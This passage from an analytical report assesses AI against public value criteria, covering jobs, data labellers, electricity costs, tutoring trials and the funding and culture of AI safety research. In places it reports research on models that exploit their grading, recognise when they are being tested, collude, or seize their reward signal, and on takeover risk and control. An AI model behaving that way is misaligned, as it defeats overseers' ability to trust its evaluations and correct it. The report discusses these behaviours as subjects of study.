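
*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a Danish study, comes closer to showing cause because it identifies which firms use AI. By late 2025, employment at firms that started using AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind its earlier trend than employment at firms that had not adopted it. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and again from less hiring. Wages did not change, and the firms were too small to affect national employment. However, firms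 choose whether to adopt AI, and small firms that already expected to hire less may have been keener to try it.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly US household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not classified as unemployed.

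But unemployment figures don't count a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and works in a café. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Both papers could be right if many graduates are settling for lesser jobs.

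The evidence on pay is mixed. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in exposed occupations after 2023, and a 10.7% decline in the lowest-paid quarter. If they are right, the decline in wage growth matters more for subsistence than any effect on programmers. But they work for Apollo, an investment firm, and they compared 321 whole occupations. An occupation's average pay can fall because its mix of workers changes, even if nobody takes a pay cut. The payroll and Danish records are better evidence, and neither shows a fall in pay.

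People can also lose a job and still meet their basic needs. Americans can stay on a parent's health insurance until they are 26, and most 23-year-olds who miss out on an office job find something else. However, American unemployment benefits depend on past earnings, so people shut out by a hiring slowdown usually can't claim them if they have never had a job. These studies measure employment and earnings, but showing a subsistence failure would require evidence of hunger, eviction or skipped medicine among people whose work AI had replaced.

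They also cover two rich countries. In 2025 the International Labour Organization estimated that about 34% of workers in high-income countries had jobs with some exposure to generative AI, compared with 11% in low-income countries. But a call-centre worker who loses a job in Manila has much less to fall back on than one in Copenhagen.

### The people who label data

The case for a failure of dignity is stronger among people who help make the models. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* magazine that workers in Nairobi had labelled descriptions of murder, torture and child sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for such material. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax, while its contracts with OpenAI set a rate of $12.50. Workers said the reading had traumatised them.

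The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then about $1.52 an hour, so the pay was low but fairly close to that of other local work. The dignity problem is that people with few alternatives took on psychological harm for the benefit of users who were much better off, as poor sellers in a kidney market would take on physical harm. Ending the work did not fix this, because when Sama cancelled the contracts early, most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects and some lost their jobs. Higher pay, proper counselling and a right to refuse the worst material would have helped them more.

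Laboratories now also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade training material. Mercor, which recruits them, said in 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. But laboratories rarely publish what their suppliers pay, so outsiders can't tell how many people still do the work that Perrigo described. Laboratories could also research ways to filter disturbing text that need fewer people to read it.

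### Electricity bills near data centres

Data centres can make electricity more expensive for people nearby, or even several states away. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to make sure enough power stations will be available. The auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centres, including planned ones, had added $9.3 billion to the total cost for 2025–26.

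PJM's grid serves about 67 million people. If households paid 40% of the extra cost (an illustrative assumption), a family of four would pay about $220 a year, or $18 a month. Most families can afford that, but it threatens the subsistence of those who already have to cut back on food or medicine, or go without, to pay for energy. In a 2020 federal survey, about a fifth of American households said they had done this.

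Data centres don't always raise electricity prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in 2025 that American states where electricity demand had grown faster tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Prices are more likely to rise when new supply can't keep up with demand, as in PJM. Data centres are also used for much besides AI.

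Regulators can protect households too. In 2025 Ohio's regulator made new large data centres served by one utility pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Whether AI pushes poor households into hardship therefore depends at least as much on public utility rules as on laboratories. Research on more efficient models would reduce the electricity needed for each answer, but people might use AI more if it became cheaper.

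### Can a chance of catastrophe count as a failure?

The wide reading became prominent in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many scientists in signing the Center for AI Safety's statement, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some warnings have since become more specific. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. Even if people survived a takeover, they would no longer control their own means of living.

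Other researchers reject attempts to put a number on such dangers. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. They object that the question treated the researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and made it hard to see how uncertain and divided they are. In a 2024 essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued that these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but nobody has a record of earlier AI catastrophes or an accepted theory for calculating the odds. The median answer in the 2023 survey also changed with the wording of the question, and was 5% for one version and 10% for another.

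These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but they don't show that the danger is small or justify ignoring it.

Bozeman's criterion gives little guidance on harm that frontier AI might cause in the future. The word "threaten" covers harm that has not happened yet. A company that stores explosives next to a school threatens the pupils even if nothing ever explodes. But the criterion sets no threshold for how likely the harm must be. It also refers to market transactions, and a laboratory could lose control of a model it had never sold. It would be strange to excuse a catastrophe because no one had paid for the model, so an analyst who counts possible future harm as a threat should apply the criterion to research as well as sales.

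An analyst would also need to decide how likely a disaster must be for a technology to fail the test. Almost every technology would fail if any chance of disaster counted, but waiting until disaster was certain would be too late. Other fields have set numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has long treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as about the most that industry should impose on a member of the public.

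In one version of the question, the 2023 survey's median of 5% applied to the next 100 years. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the British limit. An estimate of 1% would be about 1 in 10,000 a year, equal to the limit. Informed people's estimates therefore differ enough to change whether the risk exceeds the limit. The limit may also be too lenient here, because it concerns the risk to one person, and if everyone died there would be nobody left to recover.

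An analyst can rely less on the number by asking who bears the burden of proof. The operator of a nuclear power station, for example, must satisfy a regulator that it is safe before starting it up. The analyst could similarly find a public value failure if experts have described a credible way for a technology to cause a catastrophe, and neither the market nor the government makes anyone show that the risk is below an agreed limit. The analyst would still have to judge what is credible, giving some weight to experiments in which models game their grading but none to a story about a robot uprising.

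Frontier AI would probably fail that test today, because no government appears to have set such a limit and the companies mostly decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough. Failing would show that a safeguard is missing, but it would not mean that a catastrophe is likely.

### Who gains from AI tutors?

The payroll evidence fits the progressive opportunity criterion better than the subsistence one. People usually learn a profession by doing its simpler tasks for someone more experienced, and companies are hiring fewer beginners where AI can do those tasks. A bad job market for a whole generation doesn't necessarily increase inequality, but a graduate with rich parents can wait a year or take an unpaid internship, while one with debts often can't.

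AI could also widen opportunity by giving every student something like a private tutor. Researchers reported several trials of this idea in 2026. In *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026), a randomly chosen half of the classrooms in the trial, within 12 schools in Sierra Leone, used Google's tutor in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied students in Tennessee who used the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial maths sessions. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant at the University of Maryland. The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD).

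| Trial | Participants | Average effect | Differences between students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone (Google & Fab AI) | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | Maths scores up 0.26 SD | Stronger students gained more |
| Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low) | Remedial students in 18 middle schools | Maths scores up 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Gains were largest in the second year, when students practised most |
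| Maryland (Liu and colleagues) | 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors | Grades down 0.37 SD among sections of the same course | Estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university |

The Sierra Leone result is large, roughly equal to more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. But students who started ahead gained more, with the effect growing by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD by which they started ahead. This implies that a student who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, while a student who started one SD below gained only about 0.06 SD. The tutor could therefore help Sierra Leone catch up with richer countries while widening the gaps between students in its classrooms. Both effects count under the progressive opportunity criterion, which gives no rule for weighing them against each other.

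The Tennessee gains were smaller but went to students who were already behind, at a cost of about $15 per student a year. It isn't clear that AI caused these gains. Oreopoulos and Low note that Khan Academy without an AI tutor produces similar gains. The typical student sent Khanmigo a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

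The Maryland result is the most alarming and the least secure. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students offered the assistant ever used it. If the whole effect came through those students, they would have lost about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15), which is hard to believe. By the end of term, only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it. Liu and colleagues think the assistant may have displaced other learning activities, and students in classes with the assistant did take part less online. But the study randomised only 30 instructors, so chance differences between teachers could explain some of the result. In the larger sample, which added similar but not identical courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which was not statistically significant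 at the 5% level.

A bigger university trial had the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that invited instructors, mostly in applied science and mathematics, to design AI tools for their own classes. The trial enrolled 7,200 students, and scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD. Many instructors built tools that made students attempt a problem before getting help. How teachers use AI probably explains more of the difference between the two trials than model quality does.

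Design may also affect who takes part. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths website in Arizona whose tutor can speak Spanish and six other languages and appears as a cartoon of the student's teacher. Goblins seemed to reach some students who were still learning English or had disabilities. The half of the 6,000 students who solved at least two problems a week scored higher than similar classmates, but they were not randomly assigned, so they may simply have been more motivated.

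### From products to research problems

Trials of products are indirect evidence about a laboratory's choice of research problems, because their results also depend on whom employers hire and how teachers run lessons. The trials are also out of date by the time they are published. For example, the Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

However, product trials can show which problems better models have not solved. Google & Fab AI write that strong gains for students who start behind "will not come for free" from more accurate or more personalised AI, and they suspect motivation and reading ability are the main barriers. In Tennessee, the obstacle was getting students to talk to the tutor. A laboratory could top every benchmark without reducing any of these barriers, so a research agenda devoted to general capability would probably leave the weakest students behind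 unless someone also worked on those barriers directly.

The employment evidence supports a similar but weaker inference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where AI does tasks for people, and was flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do the tasks themselves. A laboratory that pursues AGI as OpenAI defines it measures its success by whether its systems outperform people at paid work. But a model that can write a whole program can also help a beginner learn to write one, so the same research could lead to either kind of use. It would be more informative to know whether the laboratory also tests how well people work with its models, and how much those people can do afterwards without the models.

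## What does AI safety research study, and who pays for it?

AI safety researchers disagree about which harms belong to their field. Some study how a future system might escape human control, while others study why an image classifier fails when a photograph is blurred. Estimates of the field's size therefore depend a lot on which research they include.

### What companies and universities publish

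Ilan Strauss and colleagues compared company and university research in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington).

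Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the team divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, OpenAI got credit for half the paper. Counted this way, safety and reliability made up about a sixth of the companies' papers and an eighth of the universities'. The universities produced more safety papers in total than the companies (438 compared with 255), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

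The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and mostly dealt with models before release. Work on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants of different races differently, came mainly from universities. When Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the testing papers, only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with what happens after release.

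The team also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight sensitive uses and effects. The table gives the number of papers, with credit divided between institutions.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share that were also safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
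| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Auditing, disclosure and standards | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Together these subjects made up about 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. None of the papers on persuasion and similar behaviour covered addiction or people's relationships with chatbots. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which companies use to block harmful requests and answers.

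The last column matters because the search found papers about a subject whether or not they discussed its risks. A paper on summarising hospital records would count towards medicine even if its authors never mentioned a danger. Only about a quarter of the medical papers were also safety papers, so research on medical risks was probably scarcer than the table suggests. The search could also miss relevant work, because a paper on chatbots that advise patients might not contain "hospital", "health insurance" or "clinician", the medical terms that Strauss and colleagues list.

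### How the definition changes the count

Strauss and colleagues identified safety papers in two stages. They first kept every paper whose title or abstract contained at least one of 23 terms, including "safety", "bias", "control", "testing" and "evaluation", which was about half of the collection. An OpenAI language model then judged whether each of these papers was about safety or reliability, leaving 1,178, or 12% of the collection.

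Safety therefore made up either half or an eighth of generative AI research, depending on whether the word "evaluation" is enough to count a paper as safety research. The smaller figure is much more sensible, since almost anyone who builds a new model evaluates it. But it relies on the language model's classifications, and Strauss and colleagues don't report checking these against human readers' classifications.

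The language model also put each safety paper into only one of eight categories. It put several papers on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users too readily, under alignment, although sycophancy affects people who use finished products. The category for risks after release therefore contains fewer papers than it should.

Strauss and colleagues' collection excludes system cards, which companies publish to describe a new model's tests and safeguards, and they didn't search Meta's website. Companies also do safety work that they don't publish. For example, a company could employ fifty engineers to catch scammers who use its chatbot, even if none of the engineers ever wrote a paper. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders can read little about these risks, but weaker evidence that companies do little about them.

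### What peer-reviewed safety research covers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed safety research from any institution, most of it peer-reviewed. On November 1, 2023, they searched two large databases of academic papers for work that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after removing papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, such as running an electricity grid.

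Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as a classifier that learns badly because some of its training examples are mislabeled. The next largest concerned a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", covered systems that rewrite their own code or take control of their reward signal, and it included the few papers on human extinction.

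The review appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article about the review, Kasirzadeh (2025) adds that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk. Kasirzadeh argues that people should therefore treat AI safety as the newest branch of safety engineering, like aviation safety, rather than mainly as an effort to prevent extinction.

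The search method made this conclusion more likely. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so the search picked up a lot of work on noisy data. It left out most preprints and all online forums such as LessWrong, where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions. The search also took place less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, so it missed nearly all the research on today's models.

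### Where safety and ethics overlap

AI ethics researchers have their own conferences, and they often argue with safety researchers about which risks deserve attention and money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the two fields in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For ethics, they used all 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. For safety, they combined 383 papers they had collected earlier with 1,397 from 35 organisations and some individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. This collection runs to July 2025 and includes many papers that were not peer reviewed.

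One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three labels for risks and up to three for remedies. Ethics papers most often addressed discrimination and exclusion, while safety papers most often addressed mistakes in designing or specifying a system, such as a benchmark that overstates what a model can do.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven problems that both fields study, including malicious use and badly specified requirements. The table gives the other five, with simplified versions of the questions researchers in each field tend to ask.

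| Shared problem | Ethics | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Can people understand a decision and challenge it? | Can researchers see what the model is doing and control it? |
| Unreliable benchmarks | Do the tests measure fairness properly? | Do the tests reveal failures, misuse and loss of control? |
| Weak governance | Who is responsible for harm? | How can developers keep a system reliable throughout its life? |
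| Secrecy about training data | Did developers use private, abusive or copyrighted material? | How did the data affect what the model can do and what it memorised? |
| Conditions that change after training | Does the system become unfair? | Does the system become less accurate? |

Other subjects belonged almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers studied algorithms that manage workers, unequal environmental harm, and people's inability to appeal automated decisions. Safety researchers studied agents that collude, systems that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer.

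The two fields also used different methods. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system affects, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers almost never did. Safety researchers had a wider range of tools for examining the inside of a model.

The two sets of abstracts have become more alike in wording over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the language of ethics. The fields may be converging, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools could also be making all papers sound the same.

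One person assigned the labels by reading abstracts, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact counts. The boundary between safety and ethics is also partly a choice. This study classifies fairness research as ethics, whereas Strauss and colleagues count research on bias as safety research.

### Staff

No frontier laboratory appears to publish the share of its staff who work on safety. The available figures are old and partial. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that about 30 people at the company had worked on AGI safety and that around half had left. His estimate didn't include staff who dealt with more immediate problems such as fraud or abuse.

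A company's promise of computing power for safety research doesn't show how much the researchers receive. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported the next year that the team responsible never received that share.

Stephen McAleese, a researcher who tracks the growth of AI safety research, estimated that the whole field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and the rest worked on subjects such as policy. These figures are rough. The careers charity 80,000 Hours also estimated about 400 for 2022, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 200 to 1,000. These estimates focus on people who want to prevent disasters from advanced AI, so they leave out most of the academics who study noisy data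 or fairness.

### Money

Companies pay for their own safety research, but they rarely separate it from the rest of their spending. Separating it cleanly would be hard, since work such as training a model to follow instructions makes the model both safer and a better product.

Governments publish clearer budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, or about $86 million at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound. Anthropic earned roughly that much in half a day at its August rate of revenue. The institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, though it doesn't own them.

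The institute does its own research and also has more than £15 million for grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme that offers up to £200,000 per project. If the institute spends all of it, it will fund at least 25 projects. The £5 million may be part of the £15 million.

Philanthropists have long supported independent safety research. In February 2025 the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical work. That is less than METR's recent $71 million in funding commitments. Neither figure measures annual spending, because a commitment can cover several years and a funder can give more or less than it advertises.

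Estimates of venture funding for AI safety depend most on which companies count as safety companies. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by then. Its stated aim is to build a safe superintelligence, so an analyst could reasonably either count all of that money as safety funding or treat the company as another frontier laboratory and count none of it.

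There is therefore no reliable figure for total safety spending or for the share that comes from companies. The imbalance between safety and the rest of AI is easier to establish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that investment in making AI more capable continues to outpace safety efforts. Its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

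### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

The AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the government announced the new name along with a stronger focus on security, including national security. Startups Magazine reported that the institute was also setting up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

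The institute published its agenda three months later. AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, meaning scientific abilities that could also help someone cause harm
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems that act without meaningful human oversight
- human influence, such as manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots
- societal resilience.

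The first three are about security in the ordinary sense, but the others are much broader. Societal resilience, a new area for 2025, covers excessive reliance on AI, unstable markets and disruption to jobs. The institute also kept teams on alignment and on control, which means limiting and monitoring a system that might not share its developers' aims. The alignment team wants methods that keep AI honest even if it becomes far more capable than people.

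The institute took on more work on crime when it changed its name, but it kept working on the problems that most people associate with AI safety. Bias and discrimination are not among the six areas. The institute prefers severe risks that the most advanced models make worse and that a government body is well placed to study. These criteria would tend to exclude bias whatever the institute was called.

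Outsiders can't measure the change more exactly, because the agenda doesn't break down the budget by area and the institute says its work is too sensitive to publish in full. For example, the agenda leaves out the details of the institute's work on dual-use science.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has twice brought together more than 100 researchers, officials and company employees to agree on priorities for safety research. Contributors came from 11 countries for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025) and from 13 for the 2026 edition. Both editions cover only technical research, not research on AI policy.

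The 2025 edition divided the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. It treated societal resilience as part of control, but the 2026 edition made resilience a fourth area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Resilience research includes work on fixing vulnerable software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that people are better protected even when someone misuses a model.

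| Subject | AI Security Institute, 2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and biological misuse | Two of its six areas | Two of its seven policy areas |
| Sexual abuse images | An emerging subject that it was exploring | A policy area |
| Harm to users | Studies of manipulation, attachment and bad advice | A policy area on mental health and consumer protection |
| Open-weight models | Part of its work on safeguards | A policy area |
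| Loss of control | Teams on autonomous systems, control and alignment | A policy area, including AI that supervises other AI |
| The economy | Tracks risks to jobs and markets | A policy area on making agents reliable enough to adopt |

The two sets of priorities are similar, partly because the organisers of the first Singapore meeting drew on a list of research areas from the UK institute, and members of the institute's staff contributed to both editions. The organisers also drew on agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

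Some of the differences come from the dates. By July 2026, people were using AI far more often for cyberattacks and to make fake nude images of real people. Models had also become better at recognising when someone was testing them, which makes a good test result harder to trust. The institute had planned research on that problem in 2025, but by 2026 the Singapore contributors described it as a major challenge in practice.

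The Singapore Consensus has no budget and is not binding. It acknowledges that research can't solve every problem it lists, and says existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. On child safety and abusive images, it describes the science as fairly mature and says the main difficulty is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove.

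## Does AI safety research escape the failures?

AI safety research does better on several of Bozeman's criteria than research that mainly makes models more capable, as one would expect of a field that aims to protect people from AI. However, no published study appears to have applied the criteria to safety research.

Whether safety research escapes the failures also depends on what counts as safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favour a broad definition that includes any project meant to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They object to defining the field by catastrophes alone. Research on biased hiring software is safety research under their definition but may not be under a narrower one. Most critics mean the narrower field, which is mainly about keeping control of very capable systems.

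### A good that markets undersupply

One company's safety work can protect people who never pay for it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether AI safety is a global public good, like a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Everyone in the world can benefit from such a good, nobody can shut a country out of it, and one country's use doesn't leave less for others. The paper's 16 co-authors came from institutions including Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

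Markets tend to undersupply such goods. Suppose a study of how models deceive their testers would cost $50 million and be worth $10 million to each of ten companies. Its total value would be $100 million, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $40 million, so each waits for another to pay.

But not every part of AI safety is a public good. The table sorts some parts by the two tests in the definition.

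| Part of AI safety | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can an owner keep others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low risk of worldwide disaster | No | No | Public |
| Published findings, tests and incident procedures | No | No | Public |
| Findings that a company keeps secret | No | Yes, at least for a time | Club |
| Researchers, chips and grant money | Yes | Yes | Private |

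Low risk is the clearest public good, because a company can't arrange for only its own customers to survive a disaster. Knowledge about how to lower the risk is different, because a company can keep it secret. Blomquist and colleagues expect most such knowledge to spread eventually, since AI researchers have usually shared their work. But they note that governments may want to keep safety tools private to stay ahead of other countries, even though sharing them would make everyone safer.

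Customers also pay for some kinds of safety. A law firm will pay more for a model that doesn't invent court cases, so companies have a commercial reason to study that problem. They have much less reason to study a danger that would mostly harm people who aren't their customers.

Safety research does badly on scarcity of providers. Many companies, universities, nonprofits and governments do some of it, but probably not enough. Spending less on safety than on capability isn't wrong in itself, just as a carmaker needn't spend more on brakes than on the rest of the car. But the Singapore Consensus lists important unsolved problems, and public budgets are too small to make up for what the market leaves out.

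AI safety research does better on benefit hoarding, because researchers publish much of their work and often release the code. How much this openness helps depends on the problem. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish "single best-shot" problems, which one breakthrough can solve for everyone, from "weakest link" problems, in which the least careful developer determines how safe everyone is. Publishing a better test for deception helps with the first kind but does little for the second, because a careless company may not run the test.

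Blomquist and colleagues also see risks in calling safety a global public good. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and countries that create most of the danger may feel less responsible. Companies that expect to give away every safety discovery may also fund less safety research.

### Who decides which dangers matter?

Safety research does worse on values articulation and aggregation. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Much of its thinking comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future.

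Ahmed and colleagues found that four activities hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads a book about superintelligence, takes a job at an AI company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. At every stage, the student hears from people who share the same basic ideas.

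In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, paid for many of the AI safety community's organisations and projects. This let one billionaire expand a research field in months, with no public decision about whether it should grow or what it should study. The fund closed when the business went bankrupt that year, but the community kept growing.

Ahmed and colleagues explain how the AI safety community produces and spreads its claims about AI, not whether those claims are true. A field with a closed culture can still reach correct conclusions, but people who read the same books are more likely to miss the same things. Drexler, who has studied advanced AI for many years, complains that the field assumes any capable AI will resemble an animal with its own drives, which puts problems in a "dangerously narrow frame".

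Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argued against a narrowly technical approach to AI safety in a 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?". Lazar summarises their argument in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*. They want "sociotechnical" research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a diagnostic model may pass every laboratory test and still harm patients if nurses have no time to question its mistakes.

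In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger of the University of Edinburgh use car safety to illustrate the problem. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. The engineers were competent and were trying to save lives. The remedy was partly technical, but before anyone could build a dummy shaped like a woman, someone had to notice that one was missing.

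In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how separate safety researchers are from the ethics researchers who might notice such gaps. They analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The share was 73.5% for collaborations that involved a safety researcher and 68.2% for those that involved an ethics researcher.

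The separation is probably less complete than the main figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had written on both subjects. The three percentages match exactly if the calculation used only two groups. For every collaboration across the divide, there were about 2.8 within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so the share within groups was 4.9 ÷ 5.9, or 83%. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the authors who wrote on both subjects or assigned each of them to one side.

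### How safety researchers reply

Some safety researchers defend a technical focus as a sensible division of labour. The essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, for example, covers only technical ways to prevent large-scale harm, while acknowledging that technical means alone can't stop mass surveillance or authoritarian governments. This focus is reasonable for one researcher, just as a cancer biologist needn't also reform health insurance, but it becomes a problem when a government or funder treats technical work as the whole of safety.

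Building a separate community also had advantages. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report that Ahmed credited the community's shared ideas with helping it grow and spread information effectively. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that researchers who worried about extinction avoided academia's constraints but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Ordinary academic committees might have dismissed the subject as science fiction.

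Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT went further at the workshop and argued that one of the field's own mathematical results supports its critics. He and Simon Zhuang studied a machine whose target includes only some of the things a person cares about. They showed that, under certain assumptions, a machine that keeps improving its score on the target can eventually make the person worse off without limit by taking resources from whatever the target leaves out.

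The same mathematics applies if the target leaves out people instead of things. A navigation app that counts only drivers' time may send more and more traffic past a school, leaving the children worse off than before. Members of the audience pointed out that the result assumes the things people care about are independent of one another. If the drivers are also the children's parents, the app's target may protect the school too.

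Other researchers are widening the field. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes work that follows Lazar and Nelson's approach. Anderson, Bengio and colleagues (2026), including the safety researcher Stuart Russell, identify seven ways AI could make social and political institutions fail. They present work on these risks as an addition to existing research on loss of control.

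Companies have also let members of the public influence safety training. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind described focus groups in which women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latino people discussed how a model should answer. The resulting rules differed in important ways from those developers had written. Anthropic trained a model on principles from the public, and it performed as well as one trained on the company's own principles and was slightly less biased.

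These exercises are better than anything that appears to exist for capability research. But like the companies' other consultations, they were about a model's behaviour, not the research agenda, so safety research still fails on values articulation and aggregation. An outsider who thinks chatbot addiction is a bigger danger than rogue agents has no regular way to influence the agenda.

The field does better on the public sphere criterion, because its arguments are unusually easy to follow. Anyone can read its main forums, although the Alignment Forum accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts, much as a journal would. Its weakness is that few people take part. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement needs a broader public base.

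### Mapping the field's public values

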